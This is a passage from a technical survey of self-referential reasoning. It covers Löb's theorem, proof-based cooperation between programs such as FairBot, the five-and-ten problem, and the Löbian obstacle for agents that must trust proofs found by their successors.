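To let a reasoner pool its reasons, Prakken had to change how defeat affects the parts of an argument. Suppose two arguments for g have strengths 0.8 and 0.7, and an argument against g has strength 0.85. The argument against g defeats each of the other two individually. In most systems an argument fails if any of its parts fails, so the combined argument for g would fail too, even if it should have a strength of 0.94. Prakken therefore doesn't let opposing arguments rebut the individual reasons before the reasoner has pooled them.

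Prakken (2019), in *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+*, criticises this earlier model because it involves considering every subset of the reasons. Ten reasons for a conclusion have 1,023 non-empty subsets, a serious burden for a bounded reasoner. The newer model groups the usable reasons for a conclusion into sets that depend on which arguments the reasoner currently accepts.

The 2005 model doesn't determine how strong a pool is. Prakken says that in general one can't calculate this from the strengths of its members, and Pollock argued the same about Brown and Smith. Pollock would represent the missing information as a belief about how reliable the reasons are together, while Prakken would include it in the preferences used to compare pools. In the base example, neither would give g a strength of 0.94 unless the reasoner had grounds for treating the two arguments for g as independent.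 Such grounds are harder to find when the arguments concern a mathematical quantity, since there may be no record of similar cases.

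## Agents that act when they find a proof

In all the models so far, searching for proofs doesn't change the outside world. For example, OSCAR's beliefs about the colour of an object don't affect that colour. But if a program searches for proofs about its own behaviour and then acts on what it finds, the search can help make a sentence true.

*AI cooperation in practice*, a post by Cousin it on the online forum LessWrong, gives a simple example. A program has access to its own source code and contains a proof checker. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for a proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3. If it finds none of these proofs, it returns 0.

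Cousin it believes that the program returns 1. For a high enough maximum proof length, this follows from a version of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might instead expect the program to return 0, because a proof that it returns 1 would apparently have to show that the program finds such a proof, which looks circular.

### Löb's theorem

Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about a sentence that states its own provability. Nothing obvious goes wrong if "this sentence is provable" has a proof, or if it has none. Löb showed that it has one, and his theorem covers many other sentences too:

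If a formal system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The system here must be at least about as strong as Peano arithmetic. One can assign a number to every sentence and every proof, so □φ ("there is a proof of φ") becomes a statement about numbers that the system can express. Löb's theorem depends on three conditions on □:

- Verification: if the system proves φ, it also proves □φ.
- Combination: the system proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
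- Introspection: the system proves □φ → □□φ.

Introspection is the positive introspection principle from epistemic logic, with provability in place of belief. The theorem also needs a self-referential sentence. For any φ, one can construct a sentence ψ such that the system proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

Now suppose that the system proves □φ → φ. It then also proves each of the following lines:

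| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Construction of ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Verification, from line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Combination, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Combination, from line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Introspection |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7, by the construction of ψ |
| 9 | □ψ | Verification, from line 8 |
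| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

Löb's theorem severely limits how far a formal system can trust its own proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the system could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, it could also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The system therefore proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it also proves. This also makes it hard for an agent to trust proofs that a later version of itself will find.

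### Smullyan's reasoners

Raymond Smullyan restated results of this kind in terms of belief in the paper *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986) and the book *Forever Undecided* (1987). His reasoners eventually believe whatever follows from their beliefs by propositional logic. The more self-aware ones also satisfy the three conditions, with "I believe" in place of "there is a proof of". If such a reasoner also has a sentence like ψ for every φ, it is "modest", meaning it believes Bφ → φ only if it believes φ.

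A puzzle in Smullyan's style illustrates the argument. A patient knows that a treatment will work if she believes it will. On an island of knights and knaves, an islander tells her, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the treatment will work." She reasons that if she came to believe he was a knight, she would believe his statement. She would also know that she believed he was a knight, so she would believe that the treatment would work, and then it would. His statement is therefore true, and he is a knight. Now that she believes this, she concludes that the treatment will work, and her belief makes it work.

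Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if it believes φ whenever it believes that it believes φ. A stable reasoner of this kind can't consistently believe that it is stable, because it would then believe BBφ → Bφ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, applied to Bφ, it would believe Bφ. Since it is stable, it would also believe φ, and so it would believe every sentence.

Possible-worlds agents can believe Bφ → φ for every φ without this trouble, because the usual language of those models has no self-referential sentences. Konolige's agent can also have Bg → g in its base set without believing g. Its self-queries loop between g and Bg. Löb's derivation avoids this loop by reaching φ through ψ.

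### Two programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem has a surprising consequence in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, a player receives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of 2.

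In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code. One of his programs cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program. However, cooperation fails if someone adds a comment to one copy or rewrites it in another programming language.

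Critch's FairBot_k bases its choice on what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code looks. It searches all proofs of at most k symbols for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. A short proof exists for a program that always cooperates, so FairBot_k cooperates with that program once k is large enough. If the proof system proves only true sentences, FairBot_k never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, such as a program that always defects, because there is no proof that such an opponent cooperates.

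For large k, FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself. One would expect both proof searches to fail, because each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

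Let p be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. The system can prove this from the code without running the search, so it proves □_k p → p, which is the premise of Löb's theorem with proof length limited to k. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues had already used the original theorem in 2014 to show that two FairBots with unlimited searches cooperate. But an unlimited search never ends if there is no proof, so no computer can run such a program reliably.

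FairBot_k checks every text of up to k symbols, and one of those texts is a proof of p along the lines of Löb's derivation. The proof contains a general statement about what follows if a short proof exists, so it doesn't have to reproduce the search. This avoids the infinite regress that would occur if each program had to run the other's search inside its own. Checking every text also avoids a loop that could trap a backward search, which might replace "the other copy cooperates" with "I cooperate" and then go back again.

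One copy can't do better by defecting at the last moment, after the other has found its proof. A program that did this would have different code from the start, and FairBot_k would never find a proof that the program cooperates.

Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study FairBot's mirror image, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. For large k, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it cooperates by default and FairBot does not, because a proof that they defect would make them do so.

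They also settle what happens when FairBot_k meets its mirror image. In their system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always make opposite choices against each other. If FairBot_k cooperated, it would have proved that its mirror image cooperates, which would be false because the mirror image would defect. So FairBot_k defects and its mirror image cooperates, for every k.

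Programs can also cooperate without Löb's theorem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes programs that simulate their opponents and respond to the result. Each program has a small chance of acting without running a simulation, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If this chance is 1 in 20, a chain of simulations lasts about 20 levels on average. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* includes a proposal for groups, in which members agree on a shared process that activates only after verifying that its activation will make everyone cooperate. This simplifies the logic, but it leaves the group open to manipulation if the process doesn't verify reliably.

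### How long the proofs may be

Löb's theorem says only that a proof exists. FairBot_k needs one of at most k symbols, and p itself mentions k. Critch therefore proved a version that keeps track of length. Let p(k) be a sentence about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the system proves

for every k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k. For two copies of FairBot_k, f(k) is simply k.

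His theorem makes several assumptions about how long proofs get:

- The system can write the number k in about log k symbols. In binary, for example, 10^100 takes 333 digits.
- Proofs may use abbreviations, so a long expression needs to appear in full only once.
- Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ adds only a fixed number of symbols.
- If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, the system can prove this fact in at most E(k) symbols, for some computable function E.
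- f(k) eventually exceeds any multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c.

The derivation then follows the same ten lines, but ψ becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Critch chooses g so that g(k) grows faster than log k while E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). Lines 1 to 8 then form a single argument that works for all large k, and its length doesn't depend on k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so the resulting proof of ψ has fewer than g(k) symbols, as line 9 requires.

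Positive introspection fails near a reasoner's length limit, but the bounded theorem still holds because it only requires the system to verify proofs of about g(k) symbols, which can be far shorter than k.

Critch also showed that the two programs need not be copies of each other. He considers any program that cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent does, with a higher length limit for opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate with each other if their parameters are large enough. If E grows no faster than k, raising the limit by 7ℓ² symbols is enough for an opponent whose code has ℓ symbols. Such programs could cooperate even if they were written in different languages, whereas the program that cooperates only with copies of itself would not.

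Critch expected E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical systems, and later versions of the theorem assumed this. Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption with a proof for one specific system, consisting of Peano arithmetic and two symbols for the actions. They showed that the verification effort E(k) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, and they formalized the whole argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The code is 159,000 lines long, 96,000 of them for this bound, and language models wrote most of it. Readers don't have to trust the models' reasoning, because Lean checks every proof, but they do have to trust that the definitions have the intended meaning.

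A polynomial is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k. But k may still have to be very large. Ignoring constants, k permanently overtakes (log₂ k)^16 only at about 3 × 10^32. The actual threshold for cooperation could be higher or lower, and the theorem doesn't give its value. Nobody could run FairBot_k's search at that size, so Duclaux and colleagues establish what the programs do by proving theorems about them.

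In September 2026 Levine posed the open problem of exactly how many symbols the shortest proof of φ might need, given a proof of □φ → φ with at most k symbols. He also asked for an explicit k above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate in some specific system. As a first step, he suggested running bounded searches in a weak system with two simple agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

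### Proofs that a search has failed

FairBot_k's cooperation with its copy depends on a search that succeeds. It is much harder for a program to prove that a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

AntiBot can't find a proof of "AntiBot defects" in at most k symbols, because it would then cooperate and the proof would have a false conclusion. Its search therefore fails and it defects, so "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof of that length. If the system could always prove that a search had failed, using a proof within that search's length limit, it would have such a proof. A reasoner can thus exhaust its budget without finding a proof and be unable to prove, within the same budget, that its search failed.

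This also limits FairBot_k, for example against a program that cooperates with everyone except FairBot's exact mirror image. The program searches for a proof that its opponent is that mirror image, and defects if it finds one. The search fails against FairBot_k, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k must prove that the search fails.

Showing that the two programs have different code isn't enough, because if the system had a short proof of a contradiction, it could also prove that their code is the same. FairBot_k therefore has to rule out any proof of a contradiction up to a length of about k, and nobody knows whether the system can do this in a proof of about the same length. So it is an open question whether FairBot_k cooperates with a program that always cooperates with it.

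### The five-and-ten problem

A self-fulfilling proof can also lead an agent to make an obviously bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10, and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that knows its own code and the code of its environment, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form

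if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y,

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems that the agent will find no such proof and take the $10. If it searches for long enough, however, it takes the $5.

Let P be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". Suppose the agent can find a proof of P. It then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in classical logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent can find a proof of P, then P is true, and the agent can prove this from its own code. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof, so the agent finds it and takes the $5.

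Löb's original theorem assumes no limit on proof length, but Critch's bounded version suggests that a large enough limit is sufficient. Demski and Garrabrant call the resulting proof spurious. Each step is valid and P is true, at least on the classical reading of "if". But on that reading it is also true that if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars. P therefore doesn't establish what would happen if the agent took the $10, which the agent needs to know.

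This agent is somewhat contrived, since it takes the $10 by default and looks only for reasons to take the $5. A less contrived agent would look for any proof of what both actions yield, stop at the first one it finds, and take the better action. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 in this simple environment, because there is a very short proof that each action yields the amount taken.

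This success is fragile, because spurious proofs can also be short. Suppose the environment does a long calculation before it pays out the $10, although the result is always the same. A proof that taking the $10 yields $10 now has to include that calculation, while a spurious proof needs only the fact that the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that once the environment is hard enough to predict, the shortest proof will be spurious.

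### Repairs and their costs

One repair, the "chicken rule", has the agent first look for a proof that it won't take some action and, if it finds one, take that action immediately. Like AntiBot, the agent can't find such a proof if its system proves only true sentences. This blocks the spurious proof of P. The environment's code shows that taking the $10 yields $10, while P says that it yields $0, so together they imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. If the first search allows slightly longer proofs than the second, a spurious proof of P would therefore have triggered the rule. The drawbacks are that the agent can't prove in advance what it will do, and that if its system proved something false, it might take a terrible action just because it had proved that it wouldn't.

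*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares this rule to exploration, in which an agent occasionally takes each action at random. Exploration also helps agents that have credences about their own acts, because it gives them some experience of actions they would normally avoid. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an action may have different consequences when it is unpredictable. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but would never hire an agent whose policy is to steal. An agent that learns from random thefts would therefore underestimate how much a policy of stealing would hurt its chances of being hired.

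Uncertainty about its own actions isn't enough to protect an agent from this problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the same trouble within that 95%. Or suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to end badly, because it imagines itself with damaged circuits. If this is why it goes left, it has made a mistake, even though it gives going right some probability.

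Another repair is for the agent to choose the action with the highest payoff it can prove it would get. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* favours such a rule. The agent then relies only on a guarantee about the action it takes, so the "if" part of the guarantee is true and the guarantee can't be empty. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $10 once its search is long enough to prove that doing so yields $10.

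However, this rule fails in a case known as Troll Bridge. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's proof system is inconsistent. If the system is consistent, crossing is safe. But the agent can use Löb's theorem to prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never crosses.

The agent could also collect every proof before it acts, instead of stopping at the first. According to a discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, nobody knows whether the problem returns if the agent collects only proofs up to some maximum length. With no maximum, the agent would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

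Finally, one could hide the agent's own code from its proof search. The agent then can't show that a proof of P would make it take the $5, so the argument can't begin. According to the discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, this restores a strict boundary between the agent's decisions and the rest of the world. Hiding the code would presumably also prevent two copies of FairBot_k from cooperating, since their proof depends on what they do when they find a proof.

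### Predictions that make themselves true

FairBot_k and the agent that takes the $5 each prove a true belief about their own behaviour before they act. Neither proof contains a mistake that more careful checking could find. A reasoner like OSCAR would find no defeater either, because each conclusion is true.

But these beliefs differ from ordinary predictions, because the search helps cause what it predicts. If Cousin It's program looked for a proof that it returns 2 before one that it returns 1, it would return 2, and that prediction would be just as correct. The accuracy of an agent's self-knowledge is therefore weak evidence that it chose well. FairBot_k does well because it looks for proofs of cooperation. Its mirror image, which looks for proofs of defection, does badly against a copy of itself for that reason.

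Demski and Garrabrant note that people have no trouble with the five-and-ten problem, even when they know that they will take the $10. Someone who tries to imagine taking the $5 might come up with an absurd explanation, such as having gone blind. This does no harm, because they have good reason to reject the $5 anyway. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the $10, and because it always takes the $5, it never tests that prediction.

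## Trusting proofs that a later self will find

An agent that runs for a long time may want to leave some decisions to a later version of itself, perhaps one with a better search method or a faster computer. It then has to decide whether to rely on proofs that it hasn't seen and perhaps couldn't find.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve successors whose decision procedure is much like their own. The successors can approve further successors in the same way, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky uses proofs because small risks add up over many self-modifications. If each modification had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 5,000 of them would almost certainly cause at least one. Proofs add no such risk at each step if the axioms are true.

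### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if its formal system proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that uses the same rule and the same system. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if there is a proof that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must infer from the existence of such a proof that the action is safe. The agent doesn't know which actions will come up, so it needs □φ → φ for every φ.

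By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. Two lines then show that no consistent system can have what the agent needs:

1. □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 (trust, applied to the sentence "0 = 1")
2. 0 = 1 (Löb's theorem, from line 1)

Limiting this trust to sentences about safety doesn't help. If the agent trusts any proof that some disastrous action is safe, then by Löb's theorem it can prove that the action is safe.

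The agent can still trust a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The chain ends there, and starting with T₁₀₀ only makes it longer. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it. For example, T₃ proves that T₂ is free of contradictions, which T₂ can't prove. This is awkward because the usual reason to build a successor is to get a better agent.

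### Ways around the obstacle

One partial remedy is an infinite sequence of sound systems (systems that prove only true sentences), each of which can prove that the next is trustworthy. Agents can then keep approving successors indefinitely, but an agent still can't approve a successor as strong as itself.

Another remedy, due to Benja Fallenstein, avoids the loss of strength. It adds a symbol κ to the system, which stands for a whole number that the system doesn't specify. The trust axioms become:

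if κ > 0 and there is a proof of φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Suppose the agent's goal is that nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps. It can check the current step itself. Its successor will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for the κ steps after that, and the agent may conclude from this that nothing will go wrong for the first κ − 1 of those steps. With the current step, that makes the κ steps the agent had to prove safe, so it can approve a successor with exactly the same system.

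Löb's theorem doesn't make the system inconsistent here because the trust axioms apply only if κ > 0, which the system can't prove. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the system's theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. An outside observer can therefore conclude that nothing will ever go wrong, but the agent itself can conclude only that nothing will go wrong for κ steps.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider the underlying puzzle only partially solved. A proof remains valid when a reasoner adds premises, but new evidence can lower a probability, so their method doesn't carry over to agents that act on probabilities, for which they offer only a very crude extension. Bounded agents are also a problem because they can't search for the best possible action, and a rule that accepts any good enough action is too weak.

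### Ruling out short contradictions

A bounded reasoner uses only proofs up to some length, so an assurance about those proofs might be enough for it. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic can't prove that Con(n) holds for every n. But it can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every text of up to n symbols. The length of that proof grows exponentially with n.

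*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) describes what logicians know about shorter proofs. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that a system's shortest proof of its own Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on the system. He asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, and Pudlák later found them for a wide class of systems that includes Peano arithmetic.

Friedman's lower bound comes from a sentence D(n) that amounts to "I have no proof of at most n symbols". Suppose that verifying a proof of n symbols inside the system takes about n^c symbols. The argument then runs as follows:

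1. If D(n) had a proof of at most n symbols, the system could verify that proof and so prove that D(n) is false. It would then contain a contradiction of about n^c symbols.
2. So Con(n^c) implies D(n), and the system has a short proof of this implication.
3. In a consistent system, any proof of D(n) has more than n symbols. A proof of Con(n^c) must therefore have roughly n symbols or more.

If c is 2, for example, ruling out contradictions of up to a million symbols takes at least about a thousand symbols.

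Pudlák's polynomial proofs use a definition of truth for sentences of limited complexity. A system can't define truth for all of its own sentences, but a short proof contains only fairly simple ones. The system can show that the axioms among them are true and that the rules preserve truth, so no short proof ends in a contradiction.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that Gödel's theorem follows from the lower bound. If a system proved that Con(n) holds for every n, it could prove any particular case by substituting a number for n. The substitution adds only about log n symbols to the proof, which is eventually fewer than the n^ε that the lower bound requires.

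Pudlák narrowed the range further for some systems that have finitely many axioms and let a proof name an object ("let c be such a number") and refer to it later. In these systems, the length of the shortest proof of Con(n), in symbols, is between about n/(log n)² and a fixed multiple of n. A reasoner that uses such a system can therefore check its own consistency up to a proof length that grows almost in proportion to its budget.

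The fixed multiple still limits which proofs an agent can trust. Trusting a proof requires that its conclusion be true, which is a stronger condition than freedom from contradiction, so establishing it probably takes at least as many symbols. Suppose that vouching for proofs of n symbols takes 10n symbols. An agent with a budget of a billion symbols could then approve a successor limited to a hundred million, which could approve one limited to ten million. Each successor would have a smaller budget, but not a weaker proof system. A fixed multiple also isn't enough for FairBot_k in the case Duclaux and colleagues left open, where it must rule out contradictions of up to about k symbols in a proof of at most k.

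There is a more basic limit on what a self-check can establish. A system that contains a contradiction proves every sentence, including Con(n). The check is therefore no use to someone who has no other reason to trust the system, and Pudlák is more interested in what one system can prove about another:

| System to be checked | Length of the checker's proof of Con(n) |
|---|---|
| One that the checker can prove consistent | About log n |
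| The checker's own system | At least n^ε, and at most polynomial in n for many systems |
| One that can prove the checker's system consistent | More than any polynomial in n, if Pudlák's conjecture is right |

The last row covers an agent that wants to build a successor with a stronger system. In the simplest such case, the stronger system just adds the axiom that the checker's system is consistent. The known proofs for this case have exponential length, according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020). A proof of the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so nobody expects one soon. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), however, finds polynomial-length proofs for an extension of Peano arithmetic by a weaker consistency statement.

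*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what this would mean for Ulphia, an imaginary reasoner who finds statements about proofs meaningful only if the proofs have a feasible length. A proof in a system she accepts that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of feasible length might convince her to stop looking for one. But if the conjecture applies to her system, any proof she could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she might reasonably keep looking.

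### Trust as a belief about the logic

One objection is that the Löbian obstacle comes from trying to justify trust in a logic L within L itself. Anyone who uses L must believe that its proofs lead to true conclusions, and people routinely believe this without proving it in L. On this view, trust is a belief about how L relates to the world, a relation that L cannot express. An agent with this belief can accept any proof in L, whoever found it, so it can leave the search to a subordinate with more computing power.

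An agent that believes L is sound uses a stronger system, L′, which consists of L and the statement that L is sound. L′ is consistent if L is sound, and an agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L. But it can't trust another agent that believes L is sound, because that agent also uses L′. Replacing the belief with "L, together with this belief, is sound" would let the agent trust itself, but would normally make the system inconsistent.

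A defender of the objection can answer that the subordinate's other beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L. This works if the subordinate only hands over proofs, because the agent can check each one before using its conclusion. But a successor acts on proofs that the agent will never see. The agent must decide in advance whether to let it do so, and the objection includes no decision rule that would permit this. The defender also uses "trust" to mean accepting another agent's proofs, while the other side uses it to mean letting that agent act.

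### Proving that safety proofs will exist

In 2025 James Payor proposed changing what the agent has to prove about its successor. *Working through a small tiling result* uses a problem from Cousin it, in which a program receives either an offer of chocolate or the code of another program, which it can accept or reject as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors.

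The obvious design calls a program good if every program in every chain that starts with it accepts chocolate. The bot takes chocolate itself and accepts Y as its successor if it finds a proof that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it would have to prove

for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

Suppose the bot accepts its own copy, and let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. Löb's theorem then implies that the system proves Y is good, which is false. So if the system is sound, the bot can't accept its own copy.

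Payor's alternative calls a program good* if it accepts chocolate and there is a proof, for each successor it accepts, that the successor is good*. The definition refers to itself only inside "there is a proof that", which the usual construction of self-referential sentences allows. The new bot accepts Y if it finds a proof that Y is good*. To accept its own copy, it now has to prove

for every Y, □good*(Y) → □good*(Y),

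which is trivially true. The bot never has to prove that its successors' proofs are correct. It only has to prove that whenever it accepts a successor, a safety proof for that successor will exist.

The new bot accepts the old bot and every successor that the old bot would accept. It rejects a bot that searches for a proof that a safety proof exists, even though that bot seems just as safe. To accept that bot, the new bot would need □□good*(Y) → □good*(Y), which is another form of self-trust.

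The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. For the third successor in a chain, the bot knows only that there is a proof that there is a proof that there is a proof that this successor takes chocolate. The bot can't remove these layers, but an observer who trusts the system can remove them one at a time and conclude that every successor takes the chocolate.

Payor calls the result brittle and notes that someone else suggested the same idea about 13 years earlier. The result works because each successor begins with a proof search, which gives a natural place to add another "there is a proof that", but most decisions don't have this form. Payor suspects that allowing any depth of nesting would amount to assuming a finite number of levels of soundness, much like the chain of T's.

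A commenter asked whether probabilities would help. If the chance of failure were at most 0.5% at the first successor, and that limit halved with each later successor, the total risk for the infinite chain would stay below 1%. Payor replied that one would then need a reason to trust the probabilities.

### Trust as not wanting to modify

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two can be the same agent at different times. This definition doesn't mention proofs, and it depends on which modifications are available.

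By this definition, an agent can distrust its later self even if neither makes a mistake in logic. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, paying is worth $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and under most decision theories it should refuse. Before the toss, an agent that follows one of those theories would want to modify its later self so that it pays on heads.

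Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It tells an agent to do what it would have committed to before it learned anything about its situation. One version chooses a response to every possible observation at once. They show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it decides. They find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes its whole plan in a single decision and never has to trust another decision. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had wanted an agent to be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

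In the older version of the theory, an agent chooses each action separately, which can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it would gain by modifying itself to press green both times. The theorem for this version therefore has to assume that the agent expects no such failures.

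For a modification that forces one particular later action, the proof compares four values:

1. The agent expects the same value from modifying itself as from an action that looks the same from outside, given that it will take the forced action later anyway.
2. This is no better than the best combination of an ordinary action now and some action later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it picks the best ordinary action now and lets its later self choose by the same decision rule.
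4. It knows that its later self will in fact use that rule. An ordinary action is therefore at least as good as the modification.

The agent needs to know its later self's rule, but not which action the rule will select. But step 3 requires it to estimate that action's value as accurately as if it knew the action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A bounded reasoner often can't do this. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note, allows for error in the estimate and finds that a modification can look better than it is by at most the size of the error. For the agent to come to trust itself fully, the error would have to shrink to zero as it learns.

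Using probabilities thus avoids Löb's theorem, but the proof needs a strong assumption about the agent's estimates in place of self-trust. Demski and colleagues hope to replace that assumption with a theory of how a reasoner forms expectations about calculations it hasn't finished, starting from logical inductors. This is difficult partly because a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, while an updateless agent is supposed to follow the plan it would have chosen at the start.

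### When others trust the reasoner

People who trust a system can sometimes prove something that the system itself can't. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, build a theorem on this, with three strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
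- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can meet all three conditions. In the simplest case, the system A always gives an answer and must determine whether a given program always stops. A program G can run A on G itself, then run forever if A answers that G always stops and stop at once if A gives any other answer.

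If A is accurate, it can't answer that G always stops, because that answer would be false. So A gives some other answer, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this short proof, but A can never give the correct answer. The paper proves similar results for planning and for deciding whether there is a path from one point in a network to another.

The people in this argument have an extra premise, that A is accurate, just as T₁ has an extra premise about T₀, but they don't reason better than A. If A used the same premise to answer that G always stops, G would run forever and the premise would be false. Unlike the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan therefore don't claim that human reasoning exceeds that of any machine. The definition of human-level reasoning is also demanding, since a system fails it if there is even one such problem,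 however contrived, that it can never solve.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a similar limitation for systems that answer with probabilities. Such a system has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the programs to which it gives an 80% chance of stopping should stop.

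## Confidence from many fallible proof steps

The agents in the last two sections never misapply a rule, because programs check every line of their proofs, but people do. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that this should lower people's confidence in their reasoning. He held that the rules of mathematics are certain but people apply them unreliably, so a reasoner must also consider how often its own reasoning has gone wrong. Hume concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

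The argument is most damaging for long proofs. If each step independently has probability ε of containing an error, a proof of n steps is error-free with probability (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, a proof of 700 steps has about an even chance of containing at least one error. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, draw the awkward conclusion that mathematical knowledge might be less justified than ordinary beliefs, which need fewer steps. Mathematicians don't claim to be especially careful either, and Henri Poincaré wrote that he was quite unable to add without making mistakes.

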